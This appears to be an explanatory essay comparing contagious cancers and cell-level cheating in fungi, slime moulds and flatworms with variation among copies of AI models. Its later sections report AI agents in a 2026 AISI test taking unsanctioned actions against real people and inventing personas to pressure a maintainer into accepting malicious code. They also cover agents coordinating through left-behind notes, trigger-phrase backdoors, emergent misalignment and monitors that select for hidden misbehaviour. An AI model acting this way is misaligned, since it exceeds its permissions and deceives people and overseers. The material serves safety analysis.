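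For decades, people saw the damage that a cancer did to clams, mussels and other bivalves without realising that it was contagious. Aktipis and colleagues mention a cancer of blood-like cells in 15 bivalve species. In some populations of soft-shell clam, it affects around 10% of the animals for most of the year and up to 95% in autumn. In their 2015 review, they described the origin of the abnormal cells as unclear. That same year, geneticists reported that cancer cells from clams at widely separated places on the North American coast belonged to one clone, which apparently spreads through seawater. They soon found other contagious clones in mussels and cockles. Bivalves have neither T cells nor MHC molecules, so these cancers cannot avoid rejection the way the dog tumour does.

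### Two tumours in Tasmanian devils

Tasmanian devils, meat-eating marsupials, have two contagious cancers called devil facial tumour 1 (DFT1) and devil facial tumour 2 (DFT2). Both grow on the face and in the mouth, spread when the animals bite one another, and are usually fatal.

The nature photographer Christo Baars took a picture of a devil with a large facial tumour in north-eastern Tasmania in 1996, when the island had an estimated 130,000 to 150,000 devils. Over the next five years, people saw similar tumours across the east of the island, according to *The role of MHC genes in contagious cancer*. Researchers later found nearly identical chromosome rearrangements in tumours from different devils, which was the first evidence that DFT1 was a single clone. *Comparative Cytogenetic Mapping and Telomere Analysis Provide Evolutionary Predictions* reports that devil numbers have fallen by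 about 80% in affected areas.

Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues (2023) sequenced or reanalysed 78 DFT1 and 41 DFT2 tumours to estimate when the two cancers began (*The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*). Tumours from later years had more mutations, so the team could work out how quickly mutations accumulate and calculate back to when each clone began.

| | DFT1 | DFT2 |
|---|---|---|
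| Estimated origin (95% credible interval) | 1986 (1982–1989) | 2011 (2009–2012) |
| Discovery | 1996 | 2014 |
| Detection lag | About 10 years (7–14) | About 3 years (2–5) |

These dates assume that mutations accumulate at a constant rate, which is only approximately true. Most DFT1 tumours gained about 202 mutations a year, but those in the north-west had about 1,200 fewer than expected, or roughly six years' worth. Stammnitz and colleagues suggest that this lineage mutated more slowly for a time, perhaps because its cells divided less often.

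A ten-year lag is not surprising for a rare disease in a wild, mainly nocturnal animal. If one devil had DFT1 in 1986 and the number of cases doubled every year, about 1,000 devils would have had it by 1996, less than 1% of the population. The real growth was probably less regular. The six main branches of DFT1 separated very early, and Stammnitz and colleagues think all six almost certainly came from one infected animal.

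Researchers found DFT2 sooner because they were already examining devils for DFT1. The two cancers look the same from the outside, but routine diagnostic screening revealed DFT2 in 2014, as *The Origins and Vulnerabilities of Two Transmissible Cancers in Tasmanian Devils* reports. Some samples looked unusual under the microscope, and further tests found a Y chromosome, which DFT1 lacks because it began in a female. *Tracing the rise of malignant cell lines* reports only 23 animals with confirmed DFT2, all on one peninsula in south-east Tasmania.

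DFT1 avoids rejection by switching off its MHC class I genes. The genes are still present, but the cells make little of the protein, so a new host's T cells find hardly any foreign fragments or foreign MHC molecules to attack. DFT2 cells usually display MHC class I. They may survive because their versions closely resemble those of the devils they infect.

DFT2 is also more common in males than in females, possibly because it came from a male and female immune systems recognise Y-chromosome proteins. Some DFT2 tumours have lost the Y chromosome, and Stammnitz and colleagues found signs that selection favoured the loss. If females do recognise those proteins, a cell without them should spread more easily, which would be immunoediting across a population of animals.

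### When the whole clone defects

In most cancers, the cheater cells grow among cells that still cooperate. A Tasmanian devil that catches DFT1, a contagious facial cancer, receives a lineage of cells that all cheat already, and the normal cells they descended from died with the first host many years ago.

Cells in such a clone still differ. One DFT1 tumour had about six times as many single-letter mutations as expected, apparently because its ancestors had lost a system for repairing DNA. One DFT2 tumour was a mixture of two populations, about 60% and 40% of the cells, from different branches of the clone. In a captive female with DFT1, one population from her facial tumour spread inside her body and another passed to her offspring. But all these lineages grow into tumours and avoid rejection. None of the differences gave an early warning, and people discovered DFT1 from the damage it did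 to an animal's face.

Similarly, if all copies of a misaligned AI model behave alike in the ways that matter, waiting for one odd copy to expose the others may not work. Safeguards could even make this failure more likely. Suppose a developer retrains a model whenever a monitor flags harmful behaviour, and releases the first version that passes. That version may have lost the harmful tendency, or it may show it only in ways the monitor misses, much as penalties favour apparent compliance in Lo and Zhao's model. A second monitor would help most if it looked for something different from the first. Shutting down one misbehaving copy does not select for hidden behaviour in the same way, because the remaining copies keep the weights they already had.

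The devil tumours are a less reliable guide to how long discovery would take. The immune system did not recognise their cells, but anyone who caught a devil with an advanced tumour could have seen the growth. The delay arose mainly because few devils had the disease and few people were examining them. A company can record everything its AI copies do, so copies that caused equally obvious damage would probably attract attention in much less than ten years.

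## Fungi, slime moulds and flatworms: bodies with and without a one-cell start

An ordinary tumour dies with its host, unlike the contagious tumours of Tasmanian devils, and in most animals each new individual grows from a single fertilised egg. Biologists call this a single-cell bottleneck. In theory, it should prevent cheater cells from accumulating over the generations. Researchers can't start a mouse from a mixture of cells that have evolved separately for months, but they can do something similar with fungi and slime moulds.

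### Sorting cheaters into separate bodies

Suppose 10% of the cells available to start new bodies are cheaters, and a body made only of cheaters cannot survive. If each body starts from one cell, about 10% of bodies consist only of cheaters and die. The rest contain no cheaters except any that arise later by mutation. If each body starts from a large mixed group, nearly every body contains about 10% cheaters and may have enough cooperators to survive.

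If 10% of cells are cheaters, a body formed from n randomly drawn cells has a 0.9^n chance of starting with no cheaters and a 0.1^n chance of starting with only cheaters.

| Founding cells | Bodies without cheaters | Bodies of cheaters only | Mixed bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | None |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 35% | Almost none | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | Almost none | 99.997% |

The difference between mixed groups and one-cell starts grows over generations. Suppose that in a mixed body each cheater leaves 1.5 times as many founding cells as each cooperator. With large mixed groups, the share of cheaters rises from 10% to 14% after one generation, 46% after five and 86% after ten. With a one-cell start, the original cheaters have no cooperators to exploit and disappear in one generation. Howe and colleagues say the one-cell bottleneck shifts selection from cells within a body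 to whole bodies.

### A fungus that can or cannot fuse

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested this idea on *Neurospora crassa*, a mould that grows as a network of fine filaments. Filaments from two colonies can fuse when they meet, and cell nuclei then move through the shared network. The nuclei compete for places in the spores much as cells in a body might compete to become eggs. A cheating nucleus gets into more spores while contributing less to the filaments that support them.

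The team started eight lines from a strain that fuses normally and eight from a mutant that cannot fuse. Twice a week they washed the spores off each culture and spread 1% of them on fresh medium, densely enough that the young colonies soon touched. Normal colonies merged into one, which mixed nuclei from many spores and kept relatedness low once mutations had arisen. Mutant colonies stayed separate, so each contained only the descendants of one spore. Both treatments passed through single-celled spores at every transfer, so a one-cell start protects a body only if the body does not later merge with its neighbours.

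After 31 transfers, which took about 15 weeks and at least 205 generations, the non-fusing lines produced about as many spores as their ancestor. Yield had fallen in all eight fusing lines, on average to a third of the original. Every fusing line contained at least one type that produced far fewer spores when grown alone, and these types made up between 15% and 87% of the spores tested. Most of them increased relative to the ancestor when the team mixed the two at a ratio of one to nine. They did so mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore output, and hardly at all by producing more spores themselves.

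The cheaters did badly without cooperators. Of the two that Bastiaans and colleagues examined most closely, one produced about a seventh as many spores as the ancestor, and the other about one sixty-fourth. Their low spore production also made cheaters easy to find. When the team grew single spores from one of the lines into separate colonies, the cheaters were pale and the cooperators bright orange. In the merged culture, the team could have told from a falling yield that something was wrong, but not which nuclei were responsible.

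The team continued the fusing lines for ten more transfers. Cheaters reached 100% in one line but became less common in six of the other seven. Tests on one of those six showed that its cheater had an advantage only while it was rare. This would be expected if common cheaters run short of cooperators to exploit, though the cooperators may also have evolved some resistance.

Despite high relatedness, three of the eight non-fusing lines also contained low-yield types. Their frequencies were 4%, 12% and 48% after 31 transfers and 10%, 28% and 53% after 41. The evidence that their yields were lower depends on a less strict statistical test, and nobody measured whether they could outcompete the ancestor. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that these types may have used enzymes or other materials that leaked from neighbouring colonies, which would not require fusion.

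The two treatments used different strains, which is a weakness of the design. To check that fusion mattered, the team put two cheaters from the fusing lines in competition with a strain they could not successfully fuse with. The cheaters' advantage disappeared, but they did not lose ground, even though their poor growth alone would have predicted it. Fusion therefore seems to explain most but not all of their success.

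### Slime moulds mixed a million at a time

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* builds its body by gathering separate cells. Its amoebae normally live alone in soil and eat bacteria. When they starve, about 10,000 of them gather into a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards heat and light. The slug then turns into a fruiting body, in which about 20% of the cells die to form a stalk and the rest become spores on top. If several clones join the same slug, one can cheat by forming less than its share of the stalk and more than its share of the spores.

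In 2011 Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Sara Fox, Joan Strassmann and David Queller published an experiment on how relatedness affects this cheating. They started 24 lines from one clone and, in each of 31 rounds, put a million thoroughly mixed spores on a fresh plate, so a new mutant was usually surrounded by cells without its mutation. After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines took more than their share of the spores when mixed with their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body alone, and in one line 69% could not. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, who later sequenced the same lines, report these results in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023). They add that total spore production fell rapidly as the share of these non-fruiting clones in a mix with the ancestor rose.

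To test whether the mutants had spread by cheating or by being better at eating bacteria, Walker and colleagues moved other lines to fresh plates every 48 hours, before the amoebae could form fruiting bodies. Non-fruiting clones hardly increased in these lines, so their advantage probably came from cheating during the multicellular stage. The sequencing also showed that more than half of the original 24 lines, which had evolved separately from the same ancestor, had acquired a mutation in the same gene, *grlG*.

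The 2011 study, described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011), tested the effect of a one-cell start less directly. The team grew 90 lines of amoebae for almost 1,000 generations, repeatedly restarting each line from one randomly chosen amoeba. The amoebae never formed fruiting bodies during the experiment, so selection could neither favour cheaters nor remove them. All 90 lines could still fruit afterwards. With no losses in roughly 90,000 generations across the lines, the rate of mutations that destroy the ability to fruit is probably below about 1 in 30,000 per generation.

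Even at that maximum rate, cheaters would make up only a small fraction of a colony grown from one amoeba. Such a colony would need some 47 doublings to reach 10^14 cells, about as many as in a human body. If the mutation did not affect growth, about 47/30,000 of the cells, or 0.16%, would be unable to fruit. That is about 160 billion cells, so a one-cell start doesn't stop variants from arising. But they are too rare to ruin the colony, and the next one-cell start separates them from the cooperators. The team calculated that even a slime mould colony as large as a blue whale could keep cheating under control.

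Evidence from the wild supports this. Strassmann and Queller sampled more than 2,000 wild clones and found none that depended on others to fruit. Howe and colleagues report an average relatedness of 0.98 among gathering cells in nature, so a clone that can't build a stalk would mostly gather with its own kind.

However, relatedness can affect the outcome for reasons other than cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild clones and kept 12 populations at high relatedness and 12 at low relatedness for ten rounds of fruiting. One clone prevailed in all the high-relatedness populations and three predominated in all the low-relatedness ones, but cheating didn't explain the difference.

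### Starting from one place

Some bodies start from a small group of neighbouring cells, which may give them some of the protection of a one-cell start. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017), in *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, treated each plate of slime mould as a body and started it with 1% cheaters that could not fruit alone. They moved spores to a new plate four times, taking them from 16 fruiting bodies that were either all at one spot or each at a different spot. To vary how the amoebae grew, they either placed them in the centre of the plate or spread them evenly.

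| Where the spores came from | Amoebae placed in the centre | Amoebae spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| One spot | Cheaters did not spread | Cheaters did not spread |
| 16 spots | Cheaters increased on all six plates | Cheaters increased on four of six plates |

Growth from the centre, combined with spores from many spots, produced the largest increase in cheaters. Inglis and colleagues had expected growth from the centre to restrain the cheaters, because it keeps related cells together. But the cheater grew faster than the ancestor as well as taking more than its share of the spores, and growth from the centre gave it more generations in which to benefit. They compared it to cancer for this reason.

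Taking spores from one spot stopped even this mutant, but chance may have helped, because cheaters were so rare at the start that a single spot could easily have contained none. The paper acknowledges that a higher starting share might have given a different result.

### Cheaters that look normal on their own

A one-cell start exposes cheaters that can't live without cooperators. It does much less against facultative cheaters, which take more than their share in a mixed group but cooperate normally among themselves.

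In 2008 Lorenzo Santorelli and his colleagues published a search for such mutants in *Dictyostelium*. They started with a pool of 10,000 mutants (Santorelli, Kuspa and colleagues, 2013, *A new social gene in Dictyostelium discoideum, chtB*). They put the pool through 20 rounds of growth, fruiting and germination in a mixed population, so mutants that preferentially became spores grew more common.

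Washington University in St. Louis' *Cheating — and getting away with it* reports that the search found roughly 180 genes whose mutation might produce cheating. The search included only mutants that could still form fruiting bodies alone. A later analysis, *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, excluded mutations that lay between genes and counted 99 genes. On either count, mutations in many different genes could produce a cheater. But the search used artificially created mutants, so it doesn't show how often these mutations arise naturally.

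The *chtB* mutant shows that a cheater may be hard to notice. In an equal mixture with its parent strain, it produced 59.9% of the spores, apparently by preventing some of the parent's cells from becoming spores. It became about 26 times as common during the search. Yet Santorelli and colleagues found no disadvantage when it grew alone. It formed normal fruiting bodies and about as many spores as its parent, and its spores germinated about as well.

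If the 10% of cheaters in the worked example were like *chtB*, the bodies they founded would survive. Inspecting each body separately would not reveal them, because they take more than their share only when mixed with non-cheaters. But they would not make cooperation collapse, since a group made only of them still builds a stalk. This may be why wild populations apparently contain many cheaters, as *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning* reports, but Strassmann and Queller found none that were unable to fruit alone.

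*In the Light of Evolution* (2011) lists several restraints on cheating besides relatedness, including kin recognition, resistance to cheaters, and harmful side effects of cheating mutations. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater* (Medina, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports one such side effect. Cheaters that cannot make stalk cells gain extra spores in a mixed fruiting body, but its stalk is shorter and its spores disperse less well. These cheaters may therefore reach fewer new places, even when cooperators are available.

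### Setting the germ line aside

Any amoeba in a slime mould slug could in principle become a spore, but in many animals only a few cells can have descendants in the next generation, and the embryo sets them apart early. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does this after four cell divisions and sea urchins after three or four. It takes about six and a half days in mice and several weeks in humans. Howe and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed the cells that produce the germ line from 16-cell sea urchin embryos or eight-cell roundworm embryos. The animals developed normally, but their gonads contained no eggs or sperm.

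This separation stops mutant body cells from taking over egg production, which a one-cell start does not prevent. Without separation, if a cell in an adult's gut acquired a mutation that made its descendants more likely to become eggs, those descendants could produce a large share of the animal's offspring. The one-cell start would then put the mutation in every cell of some offspring and leave the others without it, so selection could remove it only after it had harmed whole animals. With separation, the gut cell cannot produce eggs, and only mutations in the germ line, or in the few embryonic cells that precede it, can reach the next generation.

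Neither arrangement protects the present body from cancer. The separation may also have evolved for other reasons. In some green algae related to *Volvox*, a cell cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long, so a colony works better if different cells do the two jobs. Howe and colleagues think this kind of benefit probably came first, and that selection against cheating may later have moved the separation to an earlier stage.

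### Flatworms and other animals that split

Humans, mice and fruit flies have both protections, but many animals lack one or both. In most of the main animal groups, some species reproduce by splitting in two or growing buds, so a new animal may start with thousands of cells. Many animals also keep stem cells throughout life that can turn into either body cells or eggs and sperm. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has such cells. It produces a new bud every few days and only occasionally reproduces sexually.

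Some laboratory strains of the planarian flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* have reproduced for decades only by splitting and regrowing the missing parts. Rearranged chromosomes apparently prevent them from making eggs and sperm, so no new worm starts from a single cell. If a stem cell in one of these worms acquired a mutation that made it divide more and specialise less, its descendants could enter both halves at every split. Their share should grow until the worms could no longer regenerate properly.

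Conflict between cell lineages does not seem to have harmed the asexual worms. Howe and colleagues report that they appear to function as well as sexual ones. Variation does seem to build up, since individual worms from asexual populations carry more varied mitochondrial DNA than worms from sexual populations. But few researchers have followed competing cell lineages in such animals, so conflict could have gone unnoticed.

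The harm could also take a long time to appear. If a worm has 10,000 stem cells, one of them a mutant, and the mutant lineage grows by 5% relative to the others between splits, that lineage would need about 190 splits to make up half of the stem cells. At one split a month, that is almost 16 years. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even decades in a laboratory might not be long enough to rule out a slow cheater.

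Several other things may keep these animals healthy. Worms whose stem cells regenerate tissue badly should lose out to other worms, and most mutations harm the cell that carries them, so competition between cells removes many of them. Even rare sexual reproduction would provide a one-cell start, and some species that seem wholly asexual may reproduce sexually unobserved. The laboratory strains probably can't reproduce sexually, so this would not explain their health.

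Policing within the body may also limit cheating. Howe and colleagues compare it to policing in honeybee colonies, where workers are less closely related than full sisters because the queen mates with many males. Workers sometimes lay eggs, but other workers quickly remove them. Immune attack and the confinement of stem cells could play a similar role where the usual protections are missing. Howe and colleagues doubt, however, that enforcement alone could have suppressed conflict enough for complex bodies to evolve. Bodies with several types of sterile cell evolved only in groups that grow by cell division, never in groups that form when separate cells come together, as in slime moulds.

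Conflict is much clearer in animals that fuse. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse and exchange blood, including stem cells. Afterwards, the cells of some strains occur only in the gonads and among the stem cells in the blood, and contribute nothing to the rest of the body. Each colony began with a fertilised egg, but fusion then mixed their lineages, much as it did in *Neurospora*. A planarian that splits has accumulated some mutations, but all its cells still come from one ancestor, which might be why they seem to conflict less than those of a fused colony.

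### When the founding cell carries the mutation

A one-cell start also does not help a new body if the founding cell is itself the cheater. Howe and colleagues describe a human example, the paternal age effect disorders. The stem cells that produce sperm keep dividing throughout a man's adult life. Some mutations make them divide more, so the mutant lineage produces a growing share of the sperm. If a sperm carrying such a mutation fertilises an egg, every cell of the child carries it too, which can cause a developmental disorder. The risk rises faster with the father's age than it would from the germ-line mutation rate alone.

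In these disorders, selection among the father's cells makes the mutation more common before the one-cell start. The start then separates mutant sperm from normal ones, so most of the man's other children may be unaffected, but it can't repair the mutation in a child who inherits it. All of that child's cells carry the mutation, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it, and doctors would have to compare them with cells from other people. Restarting AI copies from one saved file has the same limit, because it discards changes that individual copies have picked up but reproduces any fault in the file.

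## Copies of a language model: what varies between them and what is inherited

A cell passes a mutation on to all its descendants, but it is less clear what running copies of an AI model pass on to later ones. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by selection to AI. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because companies will run many kinds of agent, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

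That argument is about competing products. The running copies of a single model are a different population, and whether they meet the conditions depends on what causes the differences between them.

### Four sources of difference

The first source is chance. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word). It calculates a score for every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

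p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one beginning an honest report and the other a false one, and the honest one scores 3 points higher. The model begins a false report 4.7% of the time at T = 1, but only 0.25% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, so does the chance of a false report. Operators can therefore reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, but copies will then repeat bad choices as consistently as good ones.

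Each word a model generates depends on the words it has already generated, so an early accident can affect the rest of a long task. If a task involves 500 decisions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, about 39% of copies will go wrong at least once. None of this changes the weights, so the next copy starts with the same probabilities.

Copies also differ in what they read. A customer writes standing instructions, a user sets a task, and the copy reads web pages, files and error messages as it works. *How to Count AIs* lists instructions like these among the inputs that shape an AI's goals, along with several stages of training and accumulated memories. It adds that nobody fully controls or observes the mixture. Instructions and context normally last for one run. They reach other copies if a person reuses the text or if one copy writes the instructions for others, as an agent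 may do when it divides a job among helpers.

Stored notes last longer. An agent that can write files may leave advice for later agents, and any agent that reads the advice may act on it, even one running a different model. Agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face shared such notes on a message board. *Interactive Alignment* compares these notes to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, sometimes across species, and that help spread antibiotic resistance.

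Finally, a developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. This changes the weights and produces a new version. Every copy of that version has the change, and so does any later version that the developer builds from it.

| Source of difference | How long it lasts | How it reaches other copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | One run | It does not, unless the copy writes something that others read |
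| Instructions and context | Usually one run | A person or another copy reuses the text |
| Stored notes | Until someone deletes them | Other copies read them |
| Fine-tuning | As long as the version exists | Every copy of the new version has it |
| Mutation in a body cell, for comparison | As long as the cell's lineage survives | Every descendant of the cell inherits it |

Fine-tuning is the closest equivalent to a germ-line mutation, since it changes what later copies start with. But a mutation begins in one cell and needs many divisions to become common, while a developer can launch thousands of copies of a fine-tuned version on the same day.

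### Variation without inheritance

If 100 copies of one model run with the same instructions and 20 misbehave by chance, staff might replace those 20 with new copies from the same file. They should still expect about 20 of the 100 to misbehave in the next round of tasks. By contrast, a body that destroyed 20 mutant cells out of 100 and let the others divide would have no mutants left, apart from any new ones.

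Hendrycks cites the Price equation as a general description of evolution. It divides the change in a trait's average across a population into the part that arises because some members leave more successors than others and the part that arises because successors differ from their predecessors. In the example, shutting down the 20 copies lowers the rate of misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, and a new round of random choices raises it by 20 points, so the total change is zero.

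If the 20 copies had instead misbehaved because they had all read the same note, replacing them would do little good while the note remained, but deleting the note could end the problem.

Copies of one model also do not clearly meet the condition about spreading. A company runs more copies when it has more work for them, and a copy that does its task well doesn't usually leave more successors than one that does it badly. Selection can act more easily on notes, which agents may reuse or ignore, and on model versions, which companies keep or withdraw. Hendrycks points out that a system may spread because it merely appears useful, so this selection need not favour what customers want.

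### The AISI test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on 122 runs in which agents attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

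| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the same day another testing organisation reported similar behaviour, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

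In 34 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the agent took no such action. The same model can therefore behave very differently from run to run, but chance was not the only cause. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. Some agents with correct instructions also took such action, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior.

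The nine runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a fresh copy would start such behaviour by itself.

The comparison between models is also uncertain. If the 44 runs with other models were evenly divided, each model had about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in 21% of runs would still have a 12% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

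The unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the 28th, when general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. Detection therefore took about three days, although nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence at a difficult task, so the runs show agents using forbidden means but not necessarily pursuing a hidden aim. AISI is also unsure how far the agents realised that they were dealing with real people.

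### One set of weights, different answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues studied variation under more uniform conditions in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, and some said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

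Every answer came from the same altered weights, so the fault was always present but showed in only some answers. At a rate of 20%, a set of ten answers would include at least one misaligned answer 89% of the time. Even a brief test would probably reveal this fault if the tester asked the right questions.

The team also trained a version to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular phrase. About half of that version's answers to the same questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than 0.1% when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have at least a 90% chance of reading 100 answers and seeing no misaligned ones. This version resembles the *chtB* slime mould, which looks normal alone and cheats only in a mixture. Testing more copies would help only if some of them were given the phrase.

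The researchers created these faults deliberately and mostly measured answers to questions. The experiments show that identical weights can produce both acceptable and harmful behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

Developers often train one model on text written by another, a practice called distillation. Lo and Zhao count it among the ways AI lineages replicate. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that harmless text can pass on harmful habits.

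Researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not simply numbers, then used the lists to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time after it. The researchers also took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and had it produce numbers. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another copy on the rest. About 10% of that copy's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from ordinary models.

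The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which a simplified version can show. Suppose that the student model has the original weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount, d. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and d is

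d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights, and other traits may come along. The argument assumes that both models started from the same weights, because otherwise the same change in outputs may require quite different changes in the weights.

Subliminal learning can therefore carry a trait from one version of a model to a related version, even when reviewers find nothing wrong with the training data. It does not link copies that are only running, because they are not training on one another's output. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's instructions instead of training it on them, the trait did not pass on.

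### Shulman's fresh copies and Hanson's reply

The idea of preventing drift by replacing copies is older than today's language models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses brain emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Like people, emulations would learn from experience, so copies of one emulation might gradually come to want different things.

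Shulman proposed saving an emulation at one moment and testing that saved state thoroughly, by staging situations and inspecting the software. Its owner could then make any number of copies, deleting each after a short period of work and starting another from the same state, so that no copy would last long enough for its values to change much. He used the term "superorganisms" for groups whose members accepted deletion, and expected competition to favour them. They could assign every short task to a copy saved when it was rested and alert, and cooperate without relying on contracts or courts. He thought they might help to enforce treaties, but might also impose bad values permanently.

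The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that using only brief copies of one saved version would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. A single version that is best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. If the copies adapt separately, their values may also change separately, and finding those changes could take a lot of resources. Hanson added that even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly. He accepted that workers trained for the same range of tasks would probably be copies of one emulation, and that this would help them cooperate a little.

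Language models already work much as Shulman proposed, because a run does not change the weights and the next run starts from the same file. In one respect this is stricter than an animal's single-cell start. Each new animal starts from a different cell, with a few mutations its parents did not have, whereas a company can start every copy from the same file for years. But the single-cell start also exposes harmful mutations to selection, and reloading a file involves no such test.

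Hanson's objection suggests why developers give fresh copies notes and memory. An agent that forgets everything has to relearn each customer's project. But those notes can undo the protection of a fresh start, as fusion did in *Neurospora*, where colonies grown from single spores merged and cheating nuclei spread among them. The AISI agents also started separately, but later ones picked up accounts and directions that an earlier one had left on the internet.

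Shulman's scheme has a similar gap. For jobs that take a long time to learn, he suggested saving a new state after the copy had learned what it needed. If the copy's values had changed by then, every copy made from that state would inherit the change, just as every cell in a body inherits a mutation in the founding cell.

### Enforcement in a simulated population

Two papers from 2026 examine what would happen if AI agents did inherit differences and compete. In *Interactive Alignment*, all the agents use the same language model with the same weights, but each farm in the simulated economy has its own written principles, which new farms inherit.

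Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. Every farm began with the principle that at least half of its beer should go to humans. Beer that went to humans could not pay for expansion, so selection worked against the principle. After each round the simulation closed 40 farms and gave their places mainly to farms that had invested most in growth. It also gave each farm a 25% chance of having one of its principles rewritten, and then had every farm revise its full list. These rates are high because faster change made the simulation cheaper. The paper reports averages over ten runs for each set of starting principles:

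| Starting principles | Share of beer that went to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 14% | 99% |
| Share, and refuse partners who do not commit to sharing | 22% | 92% |
| As above, and also refuse partners who do not enforce the rule | 27% | 76% |
| As above, but enforce less strictly when sharing is rare | 33% | 77% |

For the first three sets, the share had fallen to about 6% in the last 20 rounds. The fourth did better throughout but also declined.

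A simple version of the paper's mathematics helps to explain the collapse. Suppose that a fraction u of farms are selfish and the rest are enforcers, who give away a share s of their beer and refuse to trade with selfish farms. Each type can then trade only with its own kind. A selfish farm's expected growth is proportional to u, and an enforcer's to (1 − s)(1 − u). The two are equal when

u = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

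If enforcers give away half their beer, u is one-third. Selfish farms spread once they make up more than a third of the population, while enforcers need more than two-thirds. A run of bad luck can occasionally push the population past the first threshold, and getting back is much harder. The fourth set of principles was meant to correct this by having enforcers give less and trade more widely when they are losing. The paper suggests that it still failed partly because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it exactly.

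The simulation also assumes that farms can read one another's principles before they trade. Real agents may have no reliable way to do this, and enforcement would be weaker if they could misrepresent their principles.

### When penalties favour pretence

Lo and Zhao's model is purely mathematical. Each generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting a few months to a year, and each type is a policy that later generations inherit. In one part of the paper, people limit the spread of systems they judge to be self-directed, meaning those that use all their resources to replicate themselves.

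In the worked example, helping people costs a system 10% of its growth, and the judges are wrong 10% of the time. A system can also pay 15% to appear helpful without being so, or 20% to spread outside human control. For a penalty π, the growth of each type as a fraction of the maximum is:

- self-directed: 1 − 0.9π
- genuinely compliant: 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π)
- only apparently compliant: 0.85
- outside human control: 0.80

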